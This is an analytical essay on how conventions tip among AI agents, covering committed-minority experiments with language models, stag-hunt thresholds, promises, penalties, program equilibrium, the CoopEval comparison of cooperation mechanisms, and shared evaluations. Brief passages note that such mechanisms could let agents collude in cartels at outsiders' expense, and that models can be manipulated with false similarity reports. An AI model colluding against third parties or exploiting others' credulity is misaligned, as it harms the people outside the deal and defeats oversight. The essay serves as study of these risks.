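In the naming experiment, the new name was no better than the old one, and the experimenters supplied the people who promoted it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that would gain from a change and had to start it themselves. The participants' preferences shifted gradually until the established norm was bad for them. Anyone who abandoned the norm early gained from acting on the new preference but was penalized for not conforming.

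A threshold model, in which a person's willingness to leave a norm depends on how many others have already left, correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm. This happened even when participants chose the penalty for non-conformity themselves, because they set it too high. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk.

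In the running example, the first agent to leave Hare loses 3 in every round until others follow, so a population of careful agents may have no one willing to go first. With a committed minority, none of them has to. Andreoni and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no committed members. Measures that gave a group a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups abandon the norm. Such a measure can shift many people's expectations at once, whereas a committed minority has to change them one encounter at a time.

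### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a version of the human experiment with language models. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, either Q or M, and then introduced agents that always chose the other. A convention counted as overturned when agents' choices matched again in 95 per cent of recent encounters. For most models this had to happen within 30 rounds. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that succeeded.

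| Model | Population | Committed to Q, to overturn M | Committed to M, to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These populations usually settled on M when they started without a history, and M was generally harder to overturn than Q. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. Committed groups smaller than those in the table left the population in a mixed state.

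If agents were unbiased and made their best reply to the last five encounters they remembered, four committed agents in a population of 24 would be enough to overturn a convention, whichever letter the population had settled on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations switched at close to this number, while Llama 2 populations needed far more for either letter. Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, and unbiased agents with that memory would switch with six committed agents in a population of 48. The Llama 3 populations needed six to abandon M but only one to abandon Q.

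These figures are rough because each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3, and a smaller group might have succeeded given more than 30 rounds. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulations with language models as an emerging but still unreliable method.

Later work by some of the same researchers, however, also found that the critical mass depends on the direction of the change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured it for many pairs of conventions in four other language models, using a mathematical model of large populations fitted to how the language models respond to their memories. In a population of DeepSeek agents, 3 per cent could replace one word for an emotion with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For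 a different pair the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible for a group of any size.

Flint and colleagues also found that the critical mass varied with population size until the population was large, and that a third option could raise or lower it. In rare cases, a change took fewer committed agents if the population first moved to an intermediate convention. An operator who has tested a convention against one alternative therefore knows little about how it would fare against another.

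### Why these thresholds do not apply to cooperation

A quarter of agents may be too few to bring a population to cooperate, and fewer than a quarter may be enough to end cooperation. In a naming game, the belief threshold is one half because a player loses the same amount from a mismatch whichever name it chose. With samples of five, the critical mass is 17 per cent in either direction. Replacing the naming payoffs with those of the running example, and changing nothing else, changes the critical mass to 40 per cent for establishing Stag and 3 per cent for destroying it.

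Committed agents also affect others differently in the two games. In the naming experiments with language models, a learner that met a committed agent lost points, which gave it a reason to switch letters. In the stag hunt, a Hare player receives 3 whatever its partner does, so meeting a committed Stag player does not show it that playing Stag would have earned 4. An agent that learns only from the rewards it has received will not respond to committed Stag players unless it happens to try Stag itself. A Stag player that meets a committed Hare player gets nothing instead of 4, and any learner will detect that loss.

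Payoffs were equal in Ashery and colleagues' trials, so the direction effects came from the models' biases towards certain letters. In a stag hunt, payoffs would also have an effect, which could reinforce or offset any bias the models have about cooperating. Data from naming games cannot show which would happen. Flint and colleagues note that they studied only conventions with equal payoffs, and that many real alternatives differ in value.

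A non-exhaustive search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that put a committed minority of AI agents into a game where cooperation is risky. The closest is the stag hunt in which Liu and colleagues reversed some agents' actions. A reversed agent's public action still changes whenever its own choice does, so the agent is not committed. The games were also too short to show one convention replacing another. A proper test could take a population that has settled on Hare, add agents that always play Stag, and increase their number until the others follow, then repeat this in reverse, starting from Stag.

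Such a test might also show that the models hardly respond. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* examines whether language models adjust their cooperation to the behaviour of others or follow fixed defaults, and its title suggests that they follow fixed defaults in the collective-risk game it studies. A population of such agents would have no critical mass, because neither a few defectors nor a cooperative minority could change how the rest behave.

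### Starting a Stag convention

If agents do respond as the best-reply model assumes, those that establish Stag by example at first earn less than they would from Hare. When 40 per cent of a Hare population commits to Stag, each committed agent initially earns 1.6 a round on average, compared with the 3 it would get from Hare. The committed agents can return to ordinary learning once more than about 87 per cent of play is Stag, because learners with samples of five then move towards Stag without any committed agents.

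Flint and colleagues found that a committed group could often stop early and still succeed. But when a third convention was available, stopping too soon let that convention take over in 3 to 13 per cent of cases. In the running example, the corresponding risk is a return to Hare.

A designer can reduce the number of committed agents by starting with a group whose members deal mainly with one another. At a threshold of 40 per cent, a group of 20 needs eight committed agents, compared with 400 in a population of a thousand. The group may then struggle to keep hunting stag, because each encounter with a Hare player from outside affects it as an encounter with a committed defector would. If the eight resume learning, the group can keep hunting stag only while outsiders account for less than about 3 per cent of its encounters. If they remain committed, the limit is about 6 per cent. If members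 know what all their partners do, instead of judging by five encounters, the limit rises to 25 per cent.

When agents differ, it also matters which ones are committed. Suppose 100 agents play Hare and can see how everyone plays. Forty of them value their partners' payoffs as much as their own and have a threshold of 0.375. The other 60 are selfish and have a threshold of 0.75. If a designer commits the 40 prosocial agents to Stag, the selfish agents see 40 per cent playing Stag and stay with Hare. If the designer instead commits 40 of the selfish agents, all the prosocial agents follow. That brings Stag to 80 per cent, so the last 20 selfish agents switch too.

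Efferson and colleagues conclude from models of human populations that targeting the people most open to change may often be the worst way to start a wider shift. Those people would have followed anyway, and once they are converted, only reluctant people remain. Starting with reluctant people may therefore spread the change further, but they are harder to convert. A developer may be able to avoid this trade-off by simply programming an agent to play Stag.

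### Protecting it from a few defectors

An agent committed to Hare in a Stag population gives up a payoff of only 1 per round. It could be malicious, but it could also be an old version that nobody has updated or an agent whose developer told it to avoid all risk. Mistakes by other agents add to the effect of committed defectors, because a learner cannot tell an accidental choice of Hare from a deliberate one. With samples of five, a population with 2 per cent committed defectors would not abandon Stag because of them alone, but it would if the other agents also chose Hare by mistake in 2 per cent of their encounters.

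Giving agents more information about how others play protects a Stag convention most when their threshold is 0.75. If learners see the whole population's play instead of five encounters, the share of defectors needed to overturn Stag rises from 3 to 25 per cent. The same information would also make a Hare convention harder to leave, raising the share of committed Stag players needed to overturn it from 40 to 75 per cent. It is therefore most useful to a designer after the population has reached Stag.

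Another way to protect a Stag convention is to lower the belief threshold. Agents that weigh their partners' payoffs equally with their own would keep the convention until about 40 per cent of the population had committed to Hare, even with samples of five. But they would earn less than a selfish agent could whenever they met a defector.

These figures also assume that a learner cannot tell its partners apart. If it could recognise them and kept a separate record of each, it could play Hare with the known defectors and Stag with everyone else. A few defectors would then prevent cooperation only in their own encounters.

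Separate records would not help in a joint project that needs everyone. In Ilami and Heydari's ten-agent stag hunt, one persistent defector would have made every hunt fail, and the other nine agents would have been better off giving up. If the hunt needed only eight agents, it could still succeed with two defectors, but only if the other eight all took part every time.

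## When honouring commitments becomes a convention

A committed minority gets the others to play Stag by playing it at a loss until they switch. Agents that can communicate might reach the same result with smaller losses by promising one another beforehand to play Stag. A promise helps only if it changes what the partner expects, and whether it does depends largely on what happens to agents that break their promises.

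### Promises that cost nothing

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and are not binding. Cheap talk cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but in the running example a believable promise could raise an agent's confidence that its partner will cooperate above the 75 per cent threshold.

Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, argued that a promise to play Stag may not be credible. In his stag hunt, two Stag players get 9 each, two Hare players get 7 each, a lone Stag player gets 0, and a Hare player whose partner plays Stag gets 8. A player who intends to play Hare still wants its partner to play Stag, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. A player who intends to play Stag wants the same, so either would promise Stag, and the partner learns nothing from the promise. This undercuts the usual case for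 payoff dominance, which assumes that players who could talk would persuade each other.

The argument holds when a Hare player gets more with a Stag partner than with another Hare player. In the running example it gets 3 either way, so it gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, and a small side benefit could decide which it does. For instance, if its operator ranks agents against their partners, a Hare player looks better when its partner ends up with nothing. When a Hare player gets less with a Stag partner, as in a pure coordination game, it benefits if its partner knows the truth, so a promise to play Stag is credible.

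Gary Charness tested the argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), an experiment in which one player sent the other a message about its intended action. When senders wrote the message before choosing their action, pairs reached the better equilibrium far more often than Aumann's reasoning would suggest. Messages helped much less when senders chose first. The order should make no difference to a player who cares only about payoffs, so people seem to treat a statement of intent as something to live up to. Clark, Kay and Sefton still found some support for Aumann's argument in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), where agreements were more fragile when players strictly preferred that their partner choose a particular action.

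### Signals and their imitators

Cheap talk may also work even if no one believes it at the start. In the model Sandholm studied, a previously unused message lets Stag players recognise one another. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) had described this kind of shift from Hare to Stag and called the message a secret handshake.

The handshake becomes less reliable when other agents copy the signal and then play Hare. An agent that honours the handshake gains 1 when the other sender honours it too, and loses 3 when the other sender is an imitator. Honouring it is therefore worthwhile only while more than 75 per cent of the agents sending the signal are sincere. This is the same belief threshold as before, but it now applies to the senders rather than the whole population, so a small group can start cooperating.

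In the running example, imitators, who send the signal but play Hare, earn 3 like every other Hare player, so only chance changes their number relative to the Hare players who don't signal. With Aumann's payoffs, an imitator earns 8 instead of 7 each time it deceives someone, so imitation spreads among Hare players. Playing Stag in response to the signal is then the better choice only if more than seven in eight senders are sincere.

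Cooperators can respond by moving to a new signal. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-Evolution of Pre-Play Signaling and Cooperation*, modelled finite populations whose signals initially have no meaning, and found that cooperation does better when more signals are available. A new signal helps until defectors start using it. That period could be short among software agents, because they can copy a string of text very easily.

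### Penalties for breaking a promise

A penalty makes a promise costly to break. Suppose an agent that promises Stag and then plays Hare loses *f*. Its payoff from Hare falls from 3 to 3 − *f*, while Stag still pays 4 if the partner joins and nothing otherwise, so the belief threshold becomes

*p*\* = (3 − *f*) / 4.

| Penalty *f* | Belief threshold *p*\* | Effect on an agent that has promised Stag |
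|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Hare is risk-dominant |
| 1 | 0.5 | Neither action is risk-dominant |
| 2 | 0.25 | Stag is risk-dominant |
| 3 | 0 | Stag is never worse than Hare |
| above 3 | below 0 | Stag is better whatever the partner does |

If both players have promised and the penalty is above 1, Stag is risk-dominant, which also changes the long-run prediction. With a penalty of 2, a population of 20 agents that have all promised needs five simultaneous errors to leave Hare and 15 to leave Stag, the reverse of the figures without a penalty.

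If the penalty for breaking a promise is above 3, Stag is the only sensible choice for an agent that has promised to play it. Its partner can then be sure of Stag and does best to play it too, even if it has promised nothing.

The threshold stays the same if the breaker pays the penalty to its partner. The payment an agent might receive depends only on its partner's action, so it doesn't affect the agent's own choice. Paying the partner has the advantage that the penalty doesn't reduce the pair's combined payoff, and an agent that hunts alone gets some compensation.

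Even a small penalty *f* can make promises informative. In the running example, an agent that plans to play Hare gets 3 if it stays silent and 3 − *f* if it promises Stag, so any penalty above zero makes silence better. Then only agents that expect to hunt stag have a reason to promise. With Aumann's payoffs, however, a successful lie raises the liar's payoff from 7 to 8, so the penalty has to exceed 1 for every liar to prefer silence.

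All these figures are for the penalty an agent expects. If an enforcer catches only one breach in ten, the nominal penalty must exceed 10 to make Stag risk-dominant, and 30 to make it the only sensible choice.

Penalties of this kind apply only to agents that chose to promise. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a similar arrangement among developers racing to build AI. Sanctioning every risky project can suppress innovation that would have benefited society. Letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and sanctioning only those who break their pledge, avoided this problem across the short races modelled. The developers' game is a race rather than a stag hunt, but in both the sanction works by making the pledge credible.

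### Watching a partner prepare

An agent may not need a promise if it can see what its partner is preparing to do. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) splits each action into preparation and execution. In a stag hunt, both hunters prepare at the same time, with gear for stag or for hare. Each then gets a noisy reading of the other's preparations and either agrees to go ahead or calls the hunt off. If either calls it off, both prepare again, and the delay makes any later payoff worth slightly less.

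This alone does not remove the bad equilibrium. If both hunters always prepare for hare and always go ahead, neither gains by preparing for stag. The result changes if hunters occasionally prepare for stag by mistake. A patient hunter can then prepare for stag every time, call off the hunt whenever its partner seems to have brought gear for hare, and wait for the partner's mistake.

In the running example, suppose the partner prepares for stag in 1 per cent of attempts and the reading is perfect. The patient hunter waits 100 attempts on average for a payoff of 4. Waiting beats taking 3 at once only if each repetition reduces the payoff's value by less than about a third of 1 per cent.

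The reading also has to be extremely accurate. In 10,000 attempts, the partner prepares for stag about 100 times and for hare about 9,900 times. A reading that is right 99 per cent of the time reports "stag" correctly about 99 times and wrongly about 99 times, so a report of stag is right only half the time. The reading must be right more than 99.7 per cent of the time for a report of stag to pass the 75 per cent threshold, even if trying again carries no penalty.

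Kuhle proves that for any fixed rate of such mistakes, the probability of ending in a joint stag hunt approaches 1 in every equilibrium as readings become precise and players lose less by repeating the game, even where Hare is risk-dominant. The proof assumes that a lone Stag player gets a little more than nothing and that a Hare player gets slightly more beside a Stag player, so the running example is a boundary case of the model. The order of the limits matters in practice. If agents' mistakes become rarer as fast as their readings of each other improve, the patient hunter may never find it worthwhile to wait.

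The result also depends on each hunter being able to refuse. If either can force the hunt to go ahead without penalty, a hunter that prepares for stag can end up hunting alone, and all the equilibria of the original game return. If the penalty for forcing is more than the most a Hare player could earn, no hunter prepared for hare will force the hunt, and Stag is selected again. If the penalty is small but not zero, the safe equilibrium can survive. Software agents could get a similar veto from a system that holds their prepared actions and carries them out only after both confirm.

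### Commitments that depend on the partner's

A computer program can contain a commitment that applies only if its partner contains the same one. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit programs that can read each other's source code before acting. In the running example, a program could play Stag if its partner's code is identical to its own and Hare otherwise. It gets 4 when it meets a copy and 3 when it meets anything else, so the player who submits it never does worse than by playing Hare and doesn't need confidence in the partner to avoid hunting stag alone.

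A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate with one that differs by a single character, even if that other program would have hunted stag. Caspar Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, proposed programs that respond to their partner's behaviour instead. With a small probability ε, such a program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates its partner and does what the partner would do against it. If the partner runs the same kind of program, the simulations nest inside one another until one of them cooperates unconditionally, and every level above it then cooperates too. With ε at 1 per cent, this takes about 100 levels on average. Against a program that always plays Hare, cooperating unconditionally lowers its payoff by 3 in one encounter out of 100, or by 0.03 per encounter on average.

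Agents may also hold private information that they have to share before they can agree. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country with a strong army and a hidden weak point. If it let inspectors in, its rival would see that war is a poor option and offer better terms, but would also find the weak point and could attack it. So the country keeps inspectors out, and the two may fight a war that both would prefer to avoid.

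Their solution is a device that discloses information only to a partner whose own device discloses in return and keeps to the agreed plan. They prove that with these devices, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least what that player could secure while the others punished it. They also build a version from programs that simulate one another. Players can gain slightly by cheating in this version, because the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If the chance of that is 1 per cent and the highest possible payoff is 4, a player can gain at most about 0.08 by cheating.

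DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency this requires. An agent would have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and sharing that code might reveal the information it wants to protect. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. The commitments of agents built on neural networks may be implicit in billions of numbers, so developers would probably have to cooperate before the agents could read one another's commitments.

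Conditional commitments make Stag possible but do not guarantee it. Two Hare players get 3 each, which is what each could secure alone, so general defection also meets the theorem's conditions. Kuhle points out that agents have more possible equilibria when they observe one another's commitments, whereas only the good equilibrium remains when they observe preparations they can still reverse.

More equilibria also give agents more ways to fail to coordinate. Suppose there are two valleys, and a hunt succeeds only if both hunters go to the same one. One developer trains its agents to commit to the north valley and another to the south. Agents from the same developer get 4 every time they meet, and would pass any test that used only such pairs. When agents from different developers meet, both get nothing, which is worse than if they had never tried to hunt the stag.

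The same can happen with notions of fairness. One developer's agents may insist on equal shares of the stag and the other's on shares proportional to effort, and each side may treat the other's offer as a breach it has committed to punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that agents will need either to coordinate on a target beforehand or to be flexible about which target they accept. Developers could agree on the targets or, if that is too difficult, on a procedure for their agents to settle such differences when the stakes are high.

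### Contracts and other mechanisms among language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements meant to put cooperation in selfish agents' interest. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. To make the games harder to recognise, they gave the actions neutral labels and did not name the games.

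Four of the games were social dilemmas, in which selfish reasoning leads to a worse outcome for everyone. They were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The fifth game was a stag hunt.

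Under repetition, the same agents had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record, with or without the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, an agent could let a mediator decide for it according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.

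Under contracting, each agent proposed a positive or negative payment for every action, which the other players would fund or receive. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect only if every player signed it. A contract that charges a player for defecting works like the penalty *f*, paid to the partner. In their prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the partner does, any charge above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. In the running example, the charge must be above 3 because an agent that hunts alone loses so much.

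The table gives average results over every combination of models. In the social dilemmas, 0 is the payoff when all defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The selection column gives results after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Stag hunt results are in points, and a joint hunt appears to be worth 5.

| Mechanism | Social dilemmas | Social dilemmas after selection | Stag hunt |
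|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated | 4.96 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Contracting did best in the social dilemmas. It recovered 88 per cent of the possible gain in the public-goods game, 84 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 78 per cent in the trust game and 71 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. In the simpler games, the models usually proposed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. This was true of 94 per cent of proposals in the public-goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only half to two thirds of the time.

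The gains were unevenly shared. In the social dilemmas, Claude averaged 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts moved points to it from other players. In the public-goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this figure varied widely between runs.

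The ranking of mechanisms in the social dilemmas is almost reversed in the stag hunt. Contracts did better than no mechanism but worse than all the others, and reputation, the weakest mechanism in the social dilemmas, did best. GPT-4o and Qwen account for much of the shortfall, since both averaged 3.53 under contracts while the other four models averaged between 4.53 and 4.94. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

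The structure of the game may also explain why reputation works. In a stag hunt, a partner's good record is evidence that the partner will play Stag, and an agent that trusts this evidence will want to play Stag too, even without a threat of punishment. In a social dilemma, by contrast, the agent would be tempted to exploit that partner unless others would punish it later. If this explanation is right, agents in an assurance game need reliable information about one another more than they need enforcement.

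Hare is the right choice for an agent that doubts its partner, so Tewolde and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as struggling to find the better equilibrium without a mechanism. Their paper does not give the stag hunt's payoffs, so readers cannot tell how confident an agent had to be in its partner for Stag to be the better choice. Selection led this group of models to full cooperation in the stag hunt even without a mechanism, so the confidence needed was evidently not too high for them, and the initial mixture must have been inside Stag's basin of attraction.

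Each combination of models had only three runs, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. In a later article, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism and that other versions could change the ranking. The software also enforced every contract automatically, so no agent could sign one and then refuse to pay. The contracting results therefore show that models can write and accept useful penalties, but not whether they would honour a promise that nobody enforces.

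### When keeping one's word sustains itself

Without an enforcer, the penalty for a breach has to come from other agents, who may refuse to hunt stag with the breaker later. Suppose every agent promises Stag, and a share *h* of them keep their promises. An agent that keeps its word gets 4*h* on average. An agent that breaks it gets 3 now. Let *m* be the number of later partners who will learn of the breach. A share *h* of them are promise-keepers who would have hunted stag with the agent and now hunt hare, which costs it 1 each time. Breaking the promise is therefore worth 3 − *hm*, and keeping it is better when

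*h* > 3 / (4 + *m*).

| Later partners who learn of a breach (*m*) | Share of promise-keepers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 26 | 10% |

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, more future encounters lower the threshold but don't remove the bad equilibrium. In theory, each mechanism in *CoopEval* can likewise support cooperation in equilibrium, but each also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects and signs nothing.

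Early breaches can stop the convention from forming. If *m* is 2 and 60 per cent of agents keep their promises, agents that respond to payoffs will increasingly keep theirs. If a faulty update lowers that share to 45 per cent in the first few rounds, the same agents will increasingly break their promises, even after the developer has fixed the fault.

Promises that nobody can reliably verify have a similar effect, because honest agents get blamed too. Suppose *m* is 8, but a partner recognises a real breach only 60 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects an honest agent 40 per cent of the time. Breaking a promise then adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of losing each later partner, equivalent to an *m* of 1.6. The share of promise-keepers needed rises from 25 to 54 per cent. A promise to deliver a file by noon is therefore a better basis for a convention than a promise to "act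 responsibly".

*m* also stays low when agents rarely meet again or can return under a new name. In the social dilemmas studied by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated much less when they changed partners every round than when they kept the same ones, even though they could see their new partners' records. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent gains little from keeping its word if its next partner would have cooperated more with an agent that had no record.

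Copies of one model could raise *m* instead. If others hold every copy responsible for a single copy's breach, the developer may lose thousands of later deals. This gives the developer a strong reason to make its agents reliable, but one malfunctioning copy can damage the reputation of all the others.

Either convention sustains itself once established. With *m* at 8 and 95 per cent of agents keeping their promises, an agent that breaks a promise loses 7.6 in cooperation, far more than the 3 needed to make Stag the only sensible choice. With 5 per cent keeping them, it loses only 0.4, because few others would have cooperated with it anyway. Agents in such a population also have little reason to make promises, so they rarely see the kept promises that could make them more trusting.

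A convention of honouring commitments can harm outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues note that the same mechanisms could help agents collude at other people's expense, and agents that reliably keep their word to one another would also keep to a cartel agreement.

An outside penalty can start the convention because it does not depend on how many agents already keep their word. If an enforcer adds a penalty of 2 while *m* is 8, the share of promise-keepers needed falls from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. Once the share is well above 25 per cent, the enforcer can withdraw, and the agents' refusals to deal with promise-breakers will sustain the convention. This works only if agents have come to expect honesty from one another. If they believe that others kept their promises solely because of the penalty, they will expect breaches when it ends, and the population will return to Hare.

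## When sharing evaluations becomes a convention

An agent that breaks a promise loses later partners only if those partners find out. They can learn about it from other agents' reports, or they may already know from a developer's tests how the agent is likely to behave. Sharing such evaluations could itself become a convention.

An agent's report describes what a partner did in a real encounter, such as hunting hare after promising stag, while a developer's test result describes how a model behaved in situations the tester arranged. The test result applies to every copy of the model, but the model may behave differently outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that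 results vary more as testers move from single models to groups of agents. A partner's record in earlier stag hunts is therefore probably better evidence of its next move than a test score.

### How a report changes play

A report changes what an agent does only if it moves the agent's belief across the threshold *p*\*. Suppose a share *x* of the population plays Stag, and a report identifies a partner's action correctly with probability *a*, whichever action it is. After a favourable report, the chance that the partner will play Stag is

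*xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *a*)).

A favourable report with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of Stag by *a*/(1 − *a*). In the running example, Stag is the better choice when the odds are above 3 to 1. If half the population plays Stag, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the report must triple them, which requires an accuracy of 75 per cent. If only 30 per cent play Stag, the odds start at 3 to 7, so the report must multiply them by seven, which requires an accuracy of 87.5 per cent.

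An unfavourable report can likewise turn an agent from Stag to Hare. A dash in the table means the agent would choose that action without any report.

| Share playing Stag | Accuracy at which a favourable report justifies Stag | Accuracy at which an unfavourable report justifies Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | – |
| 30% | 87.5% | – |
| 50% | 75% | – |
| 70% | 56% | – |
| 80% | – | 57% |
| 90% | – | 75% |
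| 95% | – | 86% |

A report that sustains cooperation in a trusting population can therefore fail to do so in a distrustful one. If reports are 80 per cent accurate and half the population plays Stag, a favourable report raises an agent's belief that its partner will play Stag to 80 per cent, and the agent hunts stag. Where only 30 per cent play Stag, the same report raises that belief to 63 per cent. The agent then hunts hare whatever it reads, so agents in that population have little reason to keep writing reports.

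More reports can make up for low accuracy. Two favourable reports, each 80 per cent accurate, multiply the odds by 16 and raise the distrustful population's belief to 87 per cent. This works only if the reporters err independently, which copies of one model may not do.

### When both partners rely on reports

So far the partner's action has been fixed, but the partner may also read a report before deciding. Suppose some agents play Stag only after a favourable report and the rest always play Hare. If reports are 80 per cent accurate and each agent sees only the one about its partner, then when two of these conditional cooperators meet, one can easily play Stag while the other plays Hare. Even if an agent is certain that its partner is a conditional cooperator, it can be only 80 per cent sure that the partner has received a favourable report about it.

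Public reports remove this uncertainty. If both agents can see both reports, they can hunt stag when both are favourable and hunt hare otherwise. The table gives the share of the population that conditional cooperators must exceed to earn more than the Hare players.

| Accuracy of reports | Each agent sees only the report about its partner | Both agents see both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | never | 50% |
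| 80% | 79% | 43% |
| 90% | 36% | 25% |
| 95% | 16% | 14% |

Making reports public helps most when they are inaccurate. At 95 per cent accuracy it makes little difference.

Biologists have studied a related problem called indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave each agent a score that rose when it helped someone and fell when it refused. A weakness of this rule is that an agent also lowers its score by refusing to help a known defector. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules that can keep cooperation stable, all of which treat such a refusal as justified.

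Those eight rules work when everyone agrees on who is good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, let each observer hold its own opinions and sometimes misperceive an action, and most of the rules stopped being stable. Suppose one observer wrongly concludes that an agent is bad. When a third agent refuses to help that agent, the observer considers the refusal justified but everyone else considers it a defection, so they disagree about the third agent as well.

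Gossip can bring differing opinions back into agreement. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs to reach enough agreement to sustain cooperation. They also found that biased gossip can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the direction of the bias. In all these models, the giver is tempted to withhold help, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunter who trusts its partner has no such temptation, but it still has to decide whether a partner's past refusal to cooperate was defection or self-protection.

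### Reputation and similarity among language models

Language models seem to have trouble with the same question. Tewolde suggests that reputation was the least effective mechanism in *CoopEval*'s social dilemmas partly because agents could see interaction histories but had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting them. The agents' written reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. This fits the theory of private opinions, but the experiment did not test whether a shared norm would have helped.

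An earlier experiment found that cooperation depended heavily on the choice of model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents saw how a partner had treated others, then decided how much to give that partner, who received twice the amount. The agents that ended each generation with the most resources passed their strategies on to the next. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not.

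An agent may instead receive a report of how similar its partner is to itself. If it expects the partner to reason as it does, it may conclude that if it cooperates, the partner will too. According to Tewolde, the preprint *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that cooperation generally rose with the similarity score that agents received. But arbitrary scores had much the same effect as scores from meaningful evaluations, and agents tended to overestimate their similarity to other models.

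Responding to an arbitrary score can lower an agent's payoff in a stag hunt. If half the population plays Stag, a random favourable report doesn't change the 50 per cent chance that a partner will play Stag. An agent that acts on the report and hunts stag earns 2 on average, instead of the 3 it would earn by hunting hare. The preprint's result therefore suggests that reports could start cooperation among language models quite easily, and that false reports could be used to exploit models that respond this readily.

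### Why a test needs a commitment behind it

Suppose a client is deciding whether to hire an AI agent, and the agent's developer can supply either a reliable agent or an unreliable one that costs less to run. The table lists the client's payoff first.

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Client hires** | 4, 2 | −6, 5 |
| **Client does not hire** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The developer earns more from an unreliable agent, so the client does not hire, and both get nothing. Suppose the client can pay 1 for a test that always detects an unreliable agent. If the client always tested, the developer would supply reliable agents. But then the client would be tempted to skip the test to save the 1, and the developer would be tempted to supply unreliable agents again. In the equilibrium where they do business, the client tests 60 per cent of the time and the developer supplies an unreliable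 agent one time in six. On average, the client earns 2.33 and the developer earns 2.

This is better for both than doing no business. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves a general version of this result for games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. If lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, the option to simulate creates equilibria that leave both players better off.

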